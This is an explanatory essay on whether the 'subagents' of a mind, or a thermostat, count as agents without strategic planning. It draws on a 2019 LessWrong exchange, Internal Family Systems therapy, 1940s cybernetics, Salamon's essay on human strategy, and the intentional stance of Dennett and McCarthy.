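# Must a subagent be strategic to count as an agent? The thermostat and the intentional stance

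## The dispute over calling parts of a mind agents

Some accounts of the human mind treat a person as a collection of components with their own goals or beliefs, rather than as a single decision-maker. People already talk this way when they say that one part of them wants to go to the party and another part wants to stay at home. Writers who take the idea further call the components subagents. They disagree about whether the name fits, because "agent" suggests something that plans, and many of the components may not plan. The dispute raises the question of how little a thing can do and still count as an agent, which philosophers also ask about animals and machines. The usual test case is the household thermostat.

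A brief exchange from May 2019 covers most of the disagreement. Kaj Sotala had just posted "Integrating disagreeing subagents", an essay on how people settle conflicts between their own beliefs and goals. It was part of his series on the mind for LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. A reader commented that they still did not love the term "subagent". The reader did not object to the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Their objection was that agents are strategic, and fragments of associative mental structure, roughly the clusters of memories and reactions that trigger one another, are not. Being strategic here means choosing actions by anticipating their consequences, including how other agents will respond. Sotala answered that in his view agents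 need not be particularly strategic: "A thermostat is technically an agent, but not a very strategic one."

### The objection and the reply

The reader's comment is compressed, and it helps to spell it out:

1. Agents are strategic.
2. Fragments of associative mental structure are not strategic, unless their output calls on other structures that are, or unless the thing in view is something like the moderator of an inner parliament.
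3. Someone who thinks of the fragments as agents will credit them with strategy they lack and will feel stuck more often. The fragments are easy to work with once one sees their apparent strategy as simple association and reinforcement.
4. So "subagent" is a poor word for them.

There are two arguments against calling the fragments agents. The first is that if agents are strategic by definition and the fragments are not strategic, the fragments are not agents. The second is practical. Even if everyone agreed that "agent" covers thermostats, a listener might still take the word to mean "planner" and start bargaining with a habit.

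Sotala's thermostat example addresses the definition but not the practical warning. He seems to partly accept that warning, since in the same reply he says that he switches freely between talking about subagents and about associative belief structures, depending on the situation. He adds that in some contexts he prefers the word "parts" because it has fewer connotations of strategy.

Sotala's essay describes an imaginary robot that can bake cookies, poke its finger at a hot stove or daydream, and that chooses by a vote among three subagents. "Cook" votes for cookies and "masochist" votes for the stove. "Safety" has one goal, keeping the finger off the stove, so at first it may vote at random between cookies and daydreaming. But voting for cookies averts the stove more reliably, because "cook" votes for them too, so reinforcement (the strengthening of behaviour that has worked) makes "safety"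 vote for cookies more and more often. Sotala wrote that one can then say "safety" has formed an alliance with "cook", in the correct belief that this will keep the finger off the stove. He acknowledged that a purely mechanical description gives the same predictions. However, the talk of alliances is often easier for people to reason with, and it draws attention to what matters in the situation.

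The reader mentioned these alliances without objecting to them. The worry is that somebody might infer that the parts act like human allies, who keep promises or drop them for a better offer, when the voting habit of "safety" does neither.

The reader also conceded that when one fragment calls on another, and that one on a third, the chain might run far enough to amount to real strategy, and "subagent" could then be a useful name for the whole web. The reader had not seen much evidence of such webs and asked whether Sotala thought it clear that they exist. Sotala said he did not know. He calls a single fragment an agent and the reader does not, but both leave open whether strategic webs exist, so they disagree more about the word "agent" than about what minds contain.

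### How a thermostat works

A basic thermostat has a temperature sensor, a dial or keypad for choosing a target temperature, and a switch that turns the heater on and off. Engineers call the target the set point. In many older models, the sensor is a strip of two metals bonded together. The metals expand by different amounts as they warm, so the strip bends and opens or closes the switch.

A switch that flipped exactly at the set point would cause trouble. With the dial at 20 degrees, the heater would come on at 19.99 and go off at 20.01, over and over, and wear itself out. Designers therefore leave a gap around the set point, the dead band, within which the switch stays as it is. Write T for the room's temperature, r for the set point and d for the width of the dead band. The whole rule is then:

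- if T falls below r − d/2, turn the heater on;
- if T rises above r + d/2, turn the heater off;
- otherwise, change nothing.

With r at 20 degrees and d at 1 degree, the heater comes on at 19.5 and runs until the room reaches 20.5. The room then cools to 19.5 and the cycle repeats. Apart from its dial setting, the device retains only whether the switch is open or closed. Because it retains this, the heater may be on or off at exactly 20 degrees, depending on whether the room last reached 19.5 or 20.5.

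A thermostat is a simple case of feedback control, which means measuring a quantity, comparing it with a target and acting to reduce the difference. "Feedback" refers to the loop in which the heater warms the room, the sensor measures the new temperature, and that measurement determines what the heater does next. A plain timer has no such loop. It runs the heater from six to eight every morning whatever the weather, and if somebody leaves a window open, the house gets cold. A thermostat would run the heater for longer, keeping the temperature near the set point as long as the heater is powerful enough. It needs no information about windows, because it responds in the same way to anything that lowers the temperature at the sensor.

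A thermostat might be called a minimal agent because it adjusts its effort to hold a target despite disturbances. On the weak reading of "agent", anything that holds a goal by feedback qualifies, including a thermostat. On the strong reading, an agent must choose its means by anticipating their results, and nothing in the thermostat's three-line rule does this. Some old wall units do contain a part called a heat anticipator, but the foresight is the engineer's. The part is a small resistor that warms the sensor while the heater runs, so the switch opens a little early and heat left in the radiators warms the room the rest of the way.

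### What a subagent is

The Alignment Forum, a companion site to LessWrong for research on AI safety, describes subagents as independently acting components of a mind, each of which might have its own goals and beliefs. It also allows a much more passive version, in which the "parts" are different sets of beliefs that a single system consults one at a time. Such a set of beliefs does not act or hold any quantity steady, so it would not count as an agent even by a standard that includes thermostats. "Subagent" can thus refer to a store of beliefs, a feedback loop or a planner, and a writer may switch between these meanings without noticing.

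Sotala's own series began with a complaint about calling whole human beings "agents". Sotala (2019), in *Sequence on non-agent and multiagent models of mind*, said that people usually think of themselves and others as entities that act on their beliefs to reach their goals. He called this a leaky abstraction, a programmer's term for a simplification that fails when a detail it was supposed to hide affects the result. If the abstraction fails for a person, one might expect it to fail at least as badly for part of a person. But the series uses "subagent" for things that sound rather like the reader's fragments. The *Sequence introduction* summarises a later essay that traces the appearance of subagents to unintegrated memory networks, which are more fragmented in some people than in others, so Sotala and his critic may well have meant the same things.

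"Subagent" sometimes means a constituent of a larger agent and sometimes a helper to which an agent delegates a task. A biologist who uses a program to predict how a protein folds has delegated a task. The biologist existed beforehand, chose the task and can close the program, and most people would say that the biologist is the only agent and the program is a tool. The conflicting parts of a mind, however, are supposed to make up the larger agent. In Sotala's robot, nobody outside the vote assigns work to "cook" and "safety". Their votes, together with the mechanism that counts them, determine what the robot does. The 2019 exchange was about constituents of this sort.

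How much evidence of planning to expect from a subagent depends on whether someone chose it for its ability to plan. A person who delegates a task can choose a helper that plans and check that it does. Nobody chose the parts of a human mind this way, so whether any of them plans has to be established case by case.

### Why a therapy calls them "parts"

Much of the discussion of subagents on LessWrong draws on Internal Family Systems (IFS), a form of psychotherapy founded by the family therapist Richard Schwartz. The IFS Institute's *Healing Interventions for Protective Systems* describes a person as a system of protective and wounded inner parts with a core Self to guide them. The therapist helps clients approach their parts from that Self, with compassion, so that the parts can give up extreme roles that trauma pushed them into.

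Sotala liked "parts" because it sounds less strategic than "subagents". Schwartz says in Spirituality & Health's interview *No Bad Parts with Dr. Richard C. Schwartz* that he got the word from his clients, who used it for what they found inside themselves. He eventually decided that they meant it literally and were describing "real inner beings" that had relationships with one another. He told Kseib (2021), in *'These parts will fight to the end to protect you'*, that parts are sub-personalities, and that they are natural and do not come from trauma.

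IFS also explicitly credits these beings with strategy. In an outline of the model from the Center for Self Leadership, parts use "a variety of strategies" to gain influence within the internal system. The outline gives two of the main groups, "managers" and "firefighters", the same goal but different strategies. Managers run daily life so as to keep painful feelings from arising, and firefighters react once such feelings have broken through, for example with drink or binge-eating. So the milder word does little to meet the reader's objection, since a client who learns to speak of parts in IFS will also learn about their strategies.

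Some who work with the model take the parts less literally. Ally, Veltz and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems in the treatment of posttraumatic stress disorder*, describe them as self-organizing patterns that show up in emotions, thoughts, bodily sensations and behaviour. Another clinical paper, *When the clinician becomes the manager*, leaves open whether parts are literal subpersonalities or just a useful way to organise conflicting motives, because its argument does not depend on the answer.

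### The word and the behaviour

Sotala and his critic would presumably agree about everything a thermostat does. If a hot lamp is next to the sensor, the heater will stay off while the rest of the house goes cold, and neither of them would expect the device to work out what had happened. They disagree here only about whether to call it an "agent", and they can resolve that by saying which abilities they mean. *Decomposing agency capabilities without desires* offers one way to do this by distinguishing an agent's goals, its capacity to carry them out, its awareness of its situation and its capacity to plan. In those terms, a thermostat has a goal of sorts and the means to pursue it, but its awareness is a single temperature reading and it cannot plan.

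Whether we call a part of a mind an agent doesn't settle what that part will do. Suppose the robot's "cook" starts voting for daydreaming. If "safety" can predict the other subagents' votes, it will switch to daydreaming at once. If it only has a habit built up by reinforcement, it will keep voting for cookies for a while, and the robot's finger may land on the stove a few times before the habit changes. Someone who thought the "alliance" was planned would not expect the burns. Sotala allows for this difference, writing that the intentional stance becomes even more useful when subagents are aware of each other and can predict each other's actions.

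A human case is harder to interpret. Sotala (2022), in *My current take on Internal Family Systems "parts"*, discusses a person in an IFS book who has a "confuser" part, which tries to distract them whenever they think about something unpleasant. He suggests that the person probably once happened to become confused while feeling uncomfortable, the confusion pushed the discomfort out of awareness, and some learning process in the brain picked up the pattern and began to repeat it. He does not believe that a sentient agent in the person's brain is trying to confuse them. From the outside, though, the confusion looks like a tactic. If it stopped bringing relief, a strategic agent would look for another distraction, whereas a learned rule would keep producing confusion until further learning gradually removed it. The reader was pointing at this sort of difference, and by 2022 Sotala's description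 of the parts had come quite close to the reader's.

They still seem to differ over the reader's practical warning that people who think of the fragments as agents get stuck. Sotala holds that even if the parts are not literally sentient, the therapy works better when one treats them as if they were, for instance by showing a "six-year-old part" the compassion one would show a real six-year-old. He argues from experience and a tentative theory of how memories change, and the reader's comment gives no data either. The trial results are not much help here. Ally and colleagues enrolled 30 patients in a 16-week group version of IFS and found fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress afterwards, but they had no comparison group, and so could not test whether the same therapy works as well without the talk of parts. Both pieces of advice may be sound, because one can be kind to a part, as to a young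 child, without expecting it to plan strategically.

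## What it means to be strategic, and where a thermostat falls short

Sotala wrote that a thermostat is an agent but not a very strategic one, which implies that strategy comes in degrees, while his critic treated it as something a thing has or lacks. Part of the difficulty is that "strategic" can refer to several abilities, and a system may have some of them without the others. Five of these abilities, from least to most demanding, are correcting an error, varying the means, changing policy, planning, and reasoning about what other agents will do.

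### Five grades of competence

*Error correction* is plain feedback control. A thermostat does it, and so does the float valve in a flush toilet, Cziko's example in *The Engineering of Purpose*. The valve can only increase or decrease the flow of water.

*Varying the means* is reaching the same end by another route when the usual one is blocked. William James gave the classic contrast in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly straight to a magnet, but if someone covers the magnet with a card, the filings stick to the card and stay there. Romeo also heads straight for Juliet, but if he meets a wall, he climbs it or finds a way round. Von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, retells Gerd Sommerhoff's observation that a rat that has learned its way through a maze to food will swim there if the maze is flooded. The rat must have learned more than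 a chain of leg movements. Varying the means needn't involve foresight, though. A robot vacuum cleaner that turns at a random angle whenever it bumps into something will eventually get round most chair legs.

*Changing policy* goes further. A policy is the rule that takes a system from what it senses to what it does, and some systems revise theirs when their actions come to have different effects. Suppose a rat gets food by pressing the left of two levers, and an experimenter then disconnects that lever and connects the right one. The rat can adapt if it keeps a running value for each lever, presses the one with the higher value, and updates that value after every press:

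new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. Let α be 0.5 and let food count as a reward of 1. The left lever starts with a value of 1, and each press without food halves it, to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. If the right lever has a value of 0.2 from an earlier success, the rat switches after three unrewarded presses.

A slightly longer formula handles sequences of actions. It adds to the reward a fraction, γ, of the value of the situation the action leads to, so a step on the way to food gains value from the food. *The Paradox of Automatic Planning* (Cushman, 2013) describes how computer scientists strung stimulus–response associations together so that local decisions have good long-run consequences. The result can look like planning, although the system doesn't consider the future when it chooses. One formal definition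 uses this distinction, defining agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects.

*Planning* means predicting the results of several actions and choosing an action by comparing them. Suppose the rat eats the same food somewhere else and becomes ill. If it chooses by stored values, it will still press the lever when it returns, because the illness hasn't changed the lever's value, whereas a rat that predicts what pressing leads to will leave the lever alone at once. A heating controller can also plan if it has a model of the house and a weather forecast. It can simulate the room's temperature under several heating schedules and pick the cheapest one that warms the room before the family gets home. That might mean running the heater at night, when electricity is cheap and the room is already warm enough, which a thermostat's rule would never do.

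Von Glasersfeld argues that planning doesn't require a future event to cause a present one. His example is someone who jogs for their health. Better health lies in the future and may never arrive, but the person jogs because they already believe, from experience, that jogging improves health.

The most demanding grade of being strategic is choosing in light of what other agents will do. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, distinguished this from ordinary planning in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Someone with parametric rationality treats their surroundings as fixed, or at least as unresponsive to their choices, while someone with strategic rationality takes into account other choosers who are trying to predict them in turn.

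Anti-aircraft fire shows the difference between parametric and strategic reasoning. If a plane is at position x and flies at velocity v, and a shell takes time τ to reach it, the gun should aim at x + vτ. If the plane flies at 100 metres a second and the shell takes ten seconds, that is a kilometre ahead of the plane. This formula is parametric because it assumes the pilot will keep flying straight. But a pilot who knows the formula can turn when the gun fires. A gunner who expects a left turn can aim left, a pilot who expects that can turn right, and so on. Neither can choose the best move without a view about what the other expects. *Taboo “equilibrium”*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, makes a similar point about bargaining between AI systems. It recommends asking what the bargainers would plausibly believe about each other, not just what they would do in a Nash equilibrium, a set of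 choices where nobody gains by changing only their own.

"Strategic" has a weaker sense, which covers any planning, and a stronger one, which requires reasoning about other planners. Sotala's critic presumably needed only the weaker sense to deny that associative fragments are agents. But the worry that people will mistake the parts of a mind for human allies concerns the stronger sense.

### Purpose without foresight: the 1943 classification

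During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces to this work a short paper that they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. It became one of the founding texts of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classified behaviour by what an observer can detect from outside, through a series of divisions:

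- **Active or passive.** In active behaviour, the object itself supplies the energy for what it does. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird.
- **Purposeful or purposeless.** Active behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event.
- **With or without feedback.** A target-seeking torpedo corrects its course by signals from the target. A snake striking at a frog moves too fast for any such correction.
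- **Predictive or non-predictive.** An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to. A cat runs towards the place where the mouse is going to be.
- **By order of prediction.** The cat predicts one path, the mouse's. Someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee two paths, and shooting with a bow or a sling requires prediction of a still higher order.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" rejects the view that all machines are purposeful. A clock serves its designer's purpose, but it doesn't move towards any final condition. A gun can be used to hit a target, but someone can also fire it at random. According to the paper, a target-seeking torpedo does have a purpose of its own.

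"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" never mentions thermostats, but a thermostat fits reasonably well beside the paper's amoeba, as a case of purposeful behaviour with feedback but without prediction. The heater has to count as part of the object, since a bare switch supplies no heat. A room at 20 degrees is not obviously a "correlation" with another object, but the system does match the paper's description of feedback, in which the margin of error relative to a goal controls what the object does.

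In the 1943 paper's scheme, feedback is enough for purpose, and only some purposeful behaviour also involves prediction. This gives limited support to the weak reading of "agent", on which anything that holds a goal by feedback qualifies. The paper did not argue that everything with a purpose is an agent, so someone could accept the whole scheme and still reserve "agent" for things that plan. Prediction in the paper's sense is also different from planning. The cat must extrapolate the mouse's path, and a gun that aims at x + vτ must extrapolate its target's, but neither needs to compare several courses of action.

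The classification also applies to behaviours, not whole creatures. A bloodhound following a trail counts as non-predictive because, according to Rosenblueth and colleagues, it can judge only how far away the source is by smell. The same dog may well predict a ball's path and run ahead of it. Sweating on a hot day corrects an error without predicting anything, even if the person is planning a holiday at the time. A thermostat has only one behaviour to classify, which may be why it is so tempting to treat a classification of that behaviour as a classification of the thermostat itself.

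### Taylor's criticism and the reply

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor argued that the definitions were too broad. He pointed out that if behaviour is any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, a still object "behaves" whenever things move around it. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A heating system warms the room, burns gas and clicks, and one might ask why the warmth is its goal and the clicking is not.

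Feedback is at least part of the reason to treat warmth, rather than clicking, as a thermostat's goal. If someone lets in cold air, the system acts to restore the warmth, but if someone muffles the clicking, it does nothing to restore the noise. An observer could find this out without knowing what the owner wanted.

A compass needle, which Taylor also discussed, is a harder case. When pushed aside, it swings back to north. Taylor paraphrased negative feedback as the effects of a thing's behaviour acting back on it to oppose whatever it is doing, and the needle seems to fit that description too.

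Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in the original paper. They also offered a thought experiment, which Cziko quotes. A car follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it makes to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human being drives it or mechanical sensors and controls guide it. The example shows well that we can recognise a purpose from behaviour, but it doesn't show that the two cars would behave alike if, say, the man hid in a shop and the driver had to decide whether to wait.

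They conceded more about the compass. They classed the needle's movement as passive but, as von Glasersfeld reports, granted that it seemed desirable to call it purposeful, with the resting position as the goal. This seems to concede too much. If the needle has a purpose, it is hard to see why James's iron filings do not, even when they are stuck to the card.

Von Glasersfeld thinks there was a better reply. The magnetic field alone determines where a compass needle comes to rest, whereas a feedback device compares what it senses with its own reference value, such as the temperature set on a thermostat's dial. In a room at 18 degrees, the heater runs if the dial is at 20 and stays off if it is at 16. This idea, which von Glasersfeld takes from the control theorist William Powers, also corrects the phrase "signals from the goal" in the 1943 paper. When the dial is at 20, nothing in the 18-degree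 room is at 20 degrees to send a signal. The goal is the reference value inside the device, and the signal comes from the room's current temperature.

This preserves the distinction between thermostats and compasses, but it would not have satisfied Taylor. In a rejoinder later that year, he admitted that he had not said what he took purpose to be, and he offered an account in terms of desires and beliefs. He used "belief" broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold, even if he had never thought about the chair. If someone can believe something without ever having thought about it, one might ask why a thermostat cannot believe that the room is cold. Dennett later argued that in a sense it can.

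### Five changes to a heating system

These abilities are easiest to tell apart when something goes wrong. The thermostat from before is set to 20 °C, and its heater comes on at 19.5 °C and goes off at 20.5 °C. It is winter, and the room loses heat steadily. The planner in the table also aims for 20 °C, but it is free to act anywhere in the house.

| Change | What a planner does | What the thermostat does |
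|---|---|---|
| An open window | Closes it | Runs the heater for longer. The room stays near 20 °C if the heater is powerful enough; if not, the heater never stops. |
| A lamp that makes the sensor read 4 °C high | Moves the lamp, or turns the dial up to 24 °C | Holds the reading near 20 °C, and so holds the room near 16 °C |
| A broken heater | Calls a repairer and borrows another heater | Closes the switch at 19.5 °C and leaves it closed while the room goes cold |
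| A cooler wired in the heater's place | Leaves the cooler off and finds another source of heat | Starts the cooler at 19.5 °C and keeps it running as the room gets colder |
| An air conditioner set to 17 °C | Turns it off, or agrees on a temperature with whoever set it | Runs the heater against it. Between 17 and 20 °C both machines run, and their relative power determines where the room settles. |

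When a window is open, the thermostat may keep the room as warm as the planner would, though with a higher heating bill. When a lamp warms its sensor, the thermostat keeps the reading where it should be while the room gets cold. This is why the title of Powers's book, *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, fits a thermostat. It controls the temperature it senses, and it controls the room's temperature only as long as the two match. A faulty thermometer can mislead a person too, but the person will also notice that they are shivering.

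The cooler makes the thermostat increase the error it would normally correct. The colder the room gets, the further it is from the 20.5 degrees that would open the switch, so the cooler never stops. A planner would foresee this on seeing the wiring, but a device could also avoid it without planning. If it kept a running value for each action, like the rat with its levers, it would eventually learn that closing the switch makes things worse, and would leave it open. The thermostat's failure therefore shows that it cannot change its policy, which is a more basic shortcoming than being unable to plan.

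The air conditioner can waste a lot of power. Suppose the heater supplies 3 kilowatts, the air conditioner runs all the time and removes 2, and no other heat enters or leaves the room. The temperature goes up and down between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees. The room gains 1 kilowatt net when the heater is on and loses 2 when it is off, so warming up takes twice as long as cooling down. The heater therefore runs two thirds of the time only to cancel the air conditioner. A parametric planner would notice the waste and switch off the air conditioner. If a colleague who likes a cool office had set it to 17, a strategic planner would also consider that the colleague might switch it on again, and might suggest 18.5.

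This comparison is a little unfair to the thermostat, because the planner has hands, eyes and a telephone. A planner with only a temperature reading and a switch could not close the window or mend the heater either. In those two cases, the thermostat mostly lacks the means to act. The cooler is a fairer test of how it chooses, because leaving the switch open would have stopped the harm. The lamp may be another, because a planner that saw the reading jump by four degrees within minutes, faster than the heater could have warmed the room, could suspect the sensor and keep heating until it read 24.

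The same caution applies to the parts of a mind. If Sotala's "confuser" kept causing confusion after this had stopped bringing relief, it might be following a learned rule, but a planner that could produce only confusion might behave in much the same way. Telling them apart would require a case where the part has a better option, even if that is just doing nothing.

### Whether people meet the standard

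If agents have to be strategic, even humans may not reliably qualify, for reasons Salamon (2010) gave in *Humans are not automatically strategic*. She was replying to another LessWrong writer, who had imagined a man whose only ambition is to become a great comedian and who prepares by watching reruns of a Garfield cartoon. Her explanation was that most ways of pursuing a goal are ineffective, just as most possible answers to a calculus test are wrong, and that neither evolution nor culture has pushed people hard enough towards the few effective ones.

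She listed things people do not automatically do when they have a goal. They do not ask what they are trying to achieve, or how they could tell whether they had achieved it. They do not become curious about information that would help and gather it. They do not test a range of methods, including unfamiliar ones, and put most of their remaining effort into whichever works best. Nor do they check that they really want the goal, or arrange their surroundings to stay motivated. Mostly, she wrote, people act from habit or impulse, or remember the goal and do something that feels associated with it. Her examples include people who type for hours a day with two fingers and never try a typing tutor, and people who train for years "to make money" without spending a few hours comparing salaries.

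*Action that feels associated with a goal* is remarkably close to what Sotala's critic said about fragments of a mind. It suggests an argument against the strong reading of "agent":

1. An agent consistently chooses its means by anticipating their results.
2. Most people, much of the time, do not.
3. So most people, much of the time, are not agents.

Almost nobody would accept the conclusion, so one of the premises has to go.

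One could attack the second premise. Salamon relied on examples and her own sense of how people behave, not on measurements, and her standard for being strategic was high. Someone who wants new shoes will usually work out which shop to visit and how to get there, and may remember that another shop is closer. That is planning, even if the person has no training in strategy and has never planned their career. Habit can also be sensible, because careful comparison takes time and people who copy their friends often get a decent result with very little effort. Salamon's examples show that people rarely plan thoroughly about the things that matter most to them, but the same people could still plan small things all day long.

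Even so, nobody plans all the time, and the word "consistently" seems to make the first premise too strict. A defender of the strong reading can drop it and say that a *capacity* for strategy is enough. The two-finger typist could look into typing lessons if someone raised the question, and a sleeping chess player still knows how to play chess. A thermostat can't plan even when planning would help. On this version, people count as agents even when they aren't planning, while thermostats still don't qualify.

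I think the capacity reply is right about people, but it needs a limit.

The relevant capacity has to be one that the system already has and would use in some ordinary circumstances. An eight-year-old who could learn calculus in ten years cannot do calculus now, and if any future ability counted, a thermostat would be an agent because someone could later connect it to a computer. Salamon thought that people could become much more strategic through training, but she guessed that perhaps one person in twenty already has the abstract reasoning skill to see why her list would help, once someone points it out. She offered no data for that figure, and the shoe-buyer example suggests that much simpler planning is common.

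The capacity reply also works less well for a part of a person than for the whole person. Salamon observed that she could know perfectly well that the glass floor of a tall building was safe without this knowledge changing the motivations that influence her behaviour. She could retrain those motivations, for instance by walking across the floor often enough. The person in this example can plan, even about how to get rid of the fear, but we can't infer from this whether the fear itself can plan. The fear changes in response to repeated walks and not to an argument, which suggests that it learns more like the rat with its levers.

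People working on their own mental and emotional states may not be especially strategic about it either. *Humans are not automatically strategic — “inner work” edition* (2026) extends Salamon's complaint to them, comparing them to someone who says they want to learn Chinese and downloads Duolingo. So a person who is capable of strategy may fail to use it on their own habits, and may be wrong to think the habits are outwitting them.

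## Dennett's intentional stance and the thermostat

People predict what cats, business rivals and chess programs will do by treating them as rational agents, often with good results. Someone who feels outwitted by a habit is treating the habit the same way. Daniel Dennett called this practice the intentional stance and built a theory of belief on it. His theory matters for the dispute about subagents because he was willing to say that a thermostat has beliefs, and because Sotala and his critic both accepted the intentional stance but still disagreed about the word "agent".

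### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971) asked in *Intentional Systems* how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. He described three strategies, which he called stances.

From the *physical stance*, the player predicts what the machine will do from its physical state and the laws of physics. In principle they could trace the energy through every component until the machine printed its move, but in practice there are far too many variables. The physical stance is most useful when something has gone wrong. For example, anyone can predict that an unplugged computer will not answer, even without knowing chess.

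From the *design stance*, the player predicts the machine's move from what its makers designed it to do, ignoring what it is made of. Someone with a copy of the program could work out the move by following the instructions by hand. They could think of the machine as a set of strategy-generators and consequence-testers, as multipliers and dividers, or as transistors and switches. At any of these levels, the prediction is correct as long as each part works as designed.

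According to Dennett, the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to predict this way. An opponent's best hope was to take the *intentional stance*, which means assuming that the machine works as designed and that the design is good. The opponent works out the best move given the machine's goals, the rules of chess and the machine's information about the position, and expects the machine to make that move. Dennett thought it a small step from there to calling the information "beliefs" and the goals "desires".

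The more convenient stances are also riskier. A design-stance prediction fails if a part breaks. An intentional-stance prediction can fail even when every part works, because the program may have a weakness that leads it to a bad move. People can switch between stances as needed. In Dennett's example, the machine's opponent uses the intentional stance, someone redesigning the machine uses the design stance, and a repairman uses the physical stance.

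Dennett called something an intentional system if taking the intentional stance toward it, by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, helps someone explain and predict what it does. He did not claim in 1971 that such a system really has beliefs, and he said that a reader who disliked the word "beliefs" could call them "Intentional whatnots" and make the same predictions. He also wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it. That makes belief sound rather like a matter of opinion, an impression he later tried to correct.

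### The beliefs and desires a system ought to have

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the procedure more fully:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Work out what an agent with those beliefs and desires ought to do, and predict that the system will do it.

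In the second step, the predictor ascribes beliefs without looking for them inside the system. Dennett's rule is to ascribe all the truths relevant to the system's interests that its experience has made available. Someone who has spent an hour in a room will know where the door is, but probably not the ratio of people in spectacles to people in trousers. They could easily have counted, but the ratio doesn't interest them. In the third step, the predictor starts with basic desires, such as those for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds desires for whatever the system believes to be the best means to them.

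False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually involves true beliefs. For example, a man in a bar may mistakenly think there is a snake on the next stool because he correctly believes that he seems to see one. The predictor first assumes that the system reasons perfectly, then lowers that estimate when the system falls short.

In the 1971 paper's example of how easily people do all this, a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. Anyone can predict which way the mouse will go without knowing about maze experiments or the mouse's training. They assume that the mouse knows where the cat and the cheese are, and that it wants to eat and to avoid being eaten.

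Dennett claimed that the intentional strategy works on people almost all the time and on most other mammals most of the time. He thought it also works on much simpler things, though there is less evidence to draw on. In his examples, a clam that believes there is danger keeps its shell shut until it is convinced that the danger has passed, and a gardener in a place with late spring storms can be advised to plant apple varieties that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking the second-best. Dennett described a thermostat in the same way, as turning off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room has reached the desired temperature.

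Dennett admitted that this was a mixed collection and that some of the examples were little more than handy metaphors. He still didn't want to separate the things that really have beliefs from those that people merely treat as if they did, because he thought the task would either go on forever or end in an arbitrary ruling.

### The lectern and the thermostat

If even lightning can "want" something, the definition may not exclude anything. Dennett tested it on the lectern in his lecture room. He supposed that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does.

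Dennett answered that attributing beliefs and desires to the lectern adds no predictive power. Everyone already knew that it would do nothing and chose the beliefs and desires to match, so a fear of falling over would have fit equally well.

Someone who has never heard of bimetallic strips can still predict how a thermostat set to 20 °C will respond to an open window or a turn of the dial, as long as they know that it "wants" the room at 20 degrees. They take the desire from the dial and the belief from the temperature at the sensor, so they can't adjust either afterwards to fit what happened.

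The computer scientist John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, had already defended this way of speaking. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he wrote that "Machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". *7 John McCarthy Papers in 7 Weeks* (2012), a programmer's notes on his work, lists three of them: the room is too hot, the room is too cold, and the room is OK. The thermostat's one goal is for the room to be OK, and it has no beliefs about tomorrow's weather.

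These beliefs fit the three-line rule of the thermostat described earlier:

| Sensor reading | Belief | What the goal recommends | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 19.5 °C | The room is too cold | Heat the room | Turns the heater on |
| 19.5 to 20.5 °C | The room is OK | Leave things alone | Changes nothing |
| Above 20.5 °C | The room is too hot | Stop heating | Turns the heater off |

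The beliefs attributed to the thermostat match its rule exactly, so an engineer who knows the rule learns nothing more from them. Dennett called the intentional description of a thermostat a "handy and largely innocuous crutch" for people who aren't good with machines.

McCarthy held that ascribing a belief to a machine is *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and *useful* when it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. He thought that ascribing beliefs is most straightforward when people know how a machine works, as with a thermostat, and most useful when they know very little about it. Even someone with the complete text of a program may need to talk about its beliefs, because they often cannot observe its current state and a full simulation might run a billion times too slowly. A programmer can also find a fault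 by asking what the program wrongly believes.

Few of these reasons apply to a thermostat. McCarthy seems to have wanted it mainly as the simplest case, and he later compared leaving out such cases to starting the number system at two because nobody needs zero. But talking about beliefs can be practical even for a thermostat. He defended a manufacturer of electric blankets who warned customers that a control left on a cold window sill would "think" the whole room was cold and overheat the bed. A customer who reads this can work out what will happen if they put the control on a radiator.

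McCarthy also preferred to ascribe mental qualities one at a time, without asking whether a machine has a mind. He noted that the machines people had found useful so far rarely had beliefs about beliefs. Strategic rationality in Elster's stronger sense requires beliefs about what other choosers expect, so a machine could have beliefs by McCarthy's standard and still be unable to be strategic in that sense.

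### What a thermostat's beliefs are about

Dennett was willing to grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, "going along with the gag". It could believe that the room is too hot or too cold, that the boiler is on or off, and that it should turn on the boiler if it wants the room warmer. He then took most of this back, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. An engineer could connect the same control mechanism to different inputs and outputs, and it would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. We can say only that it believes some A is too F, and that it should do K if it wants A to be more F, where A depends on what the mechanism is connected to.

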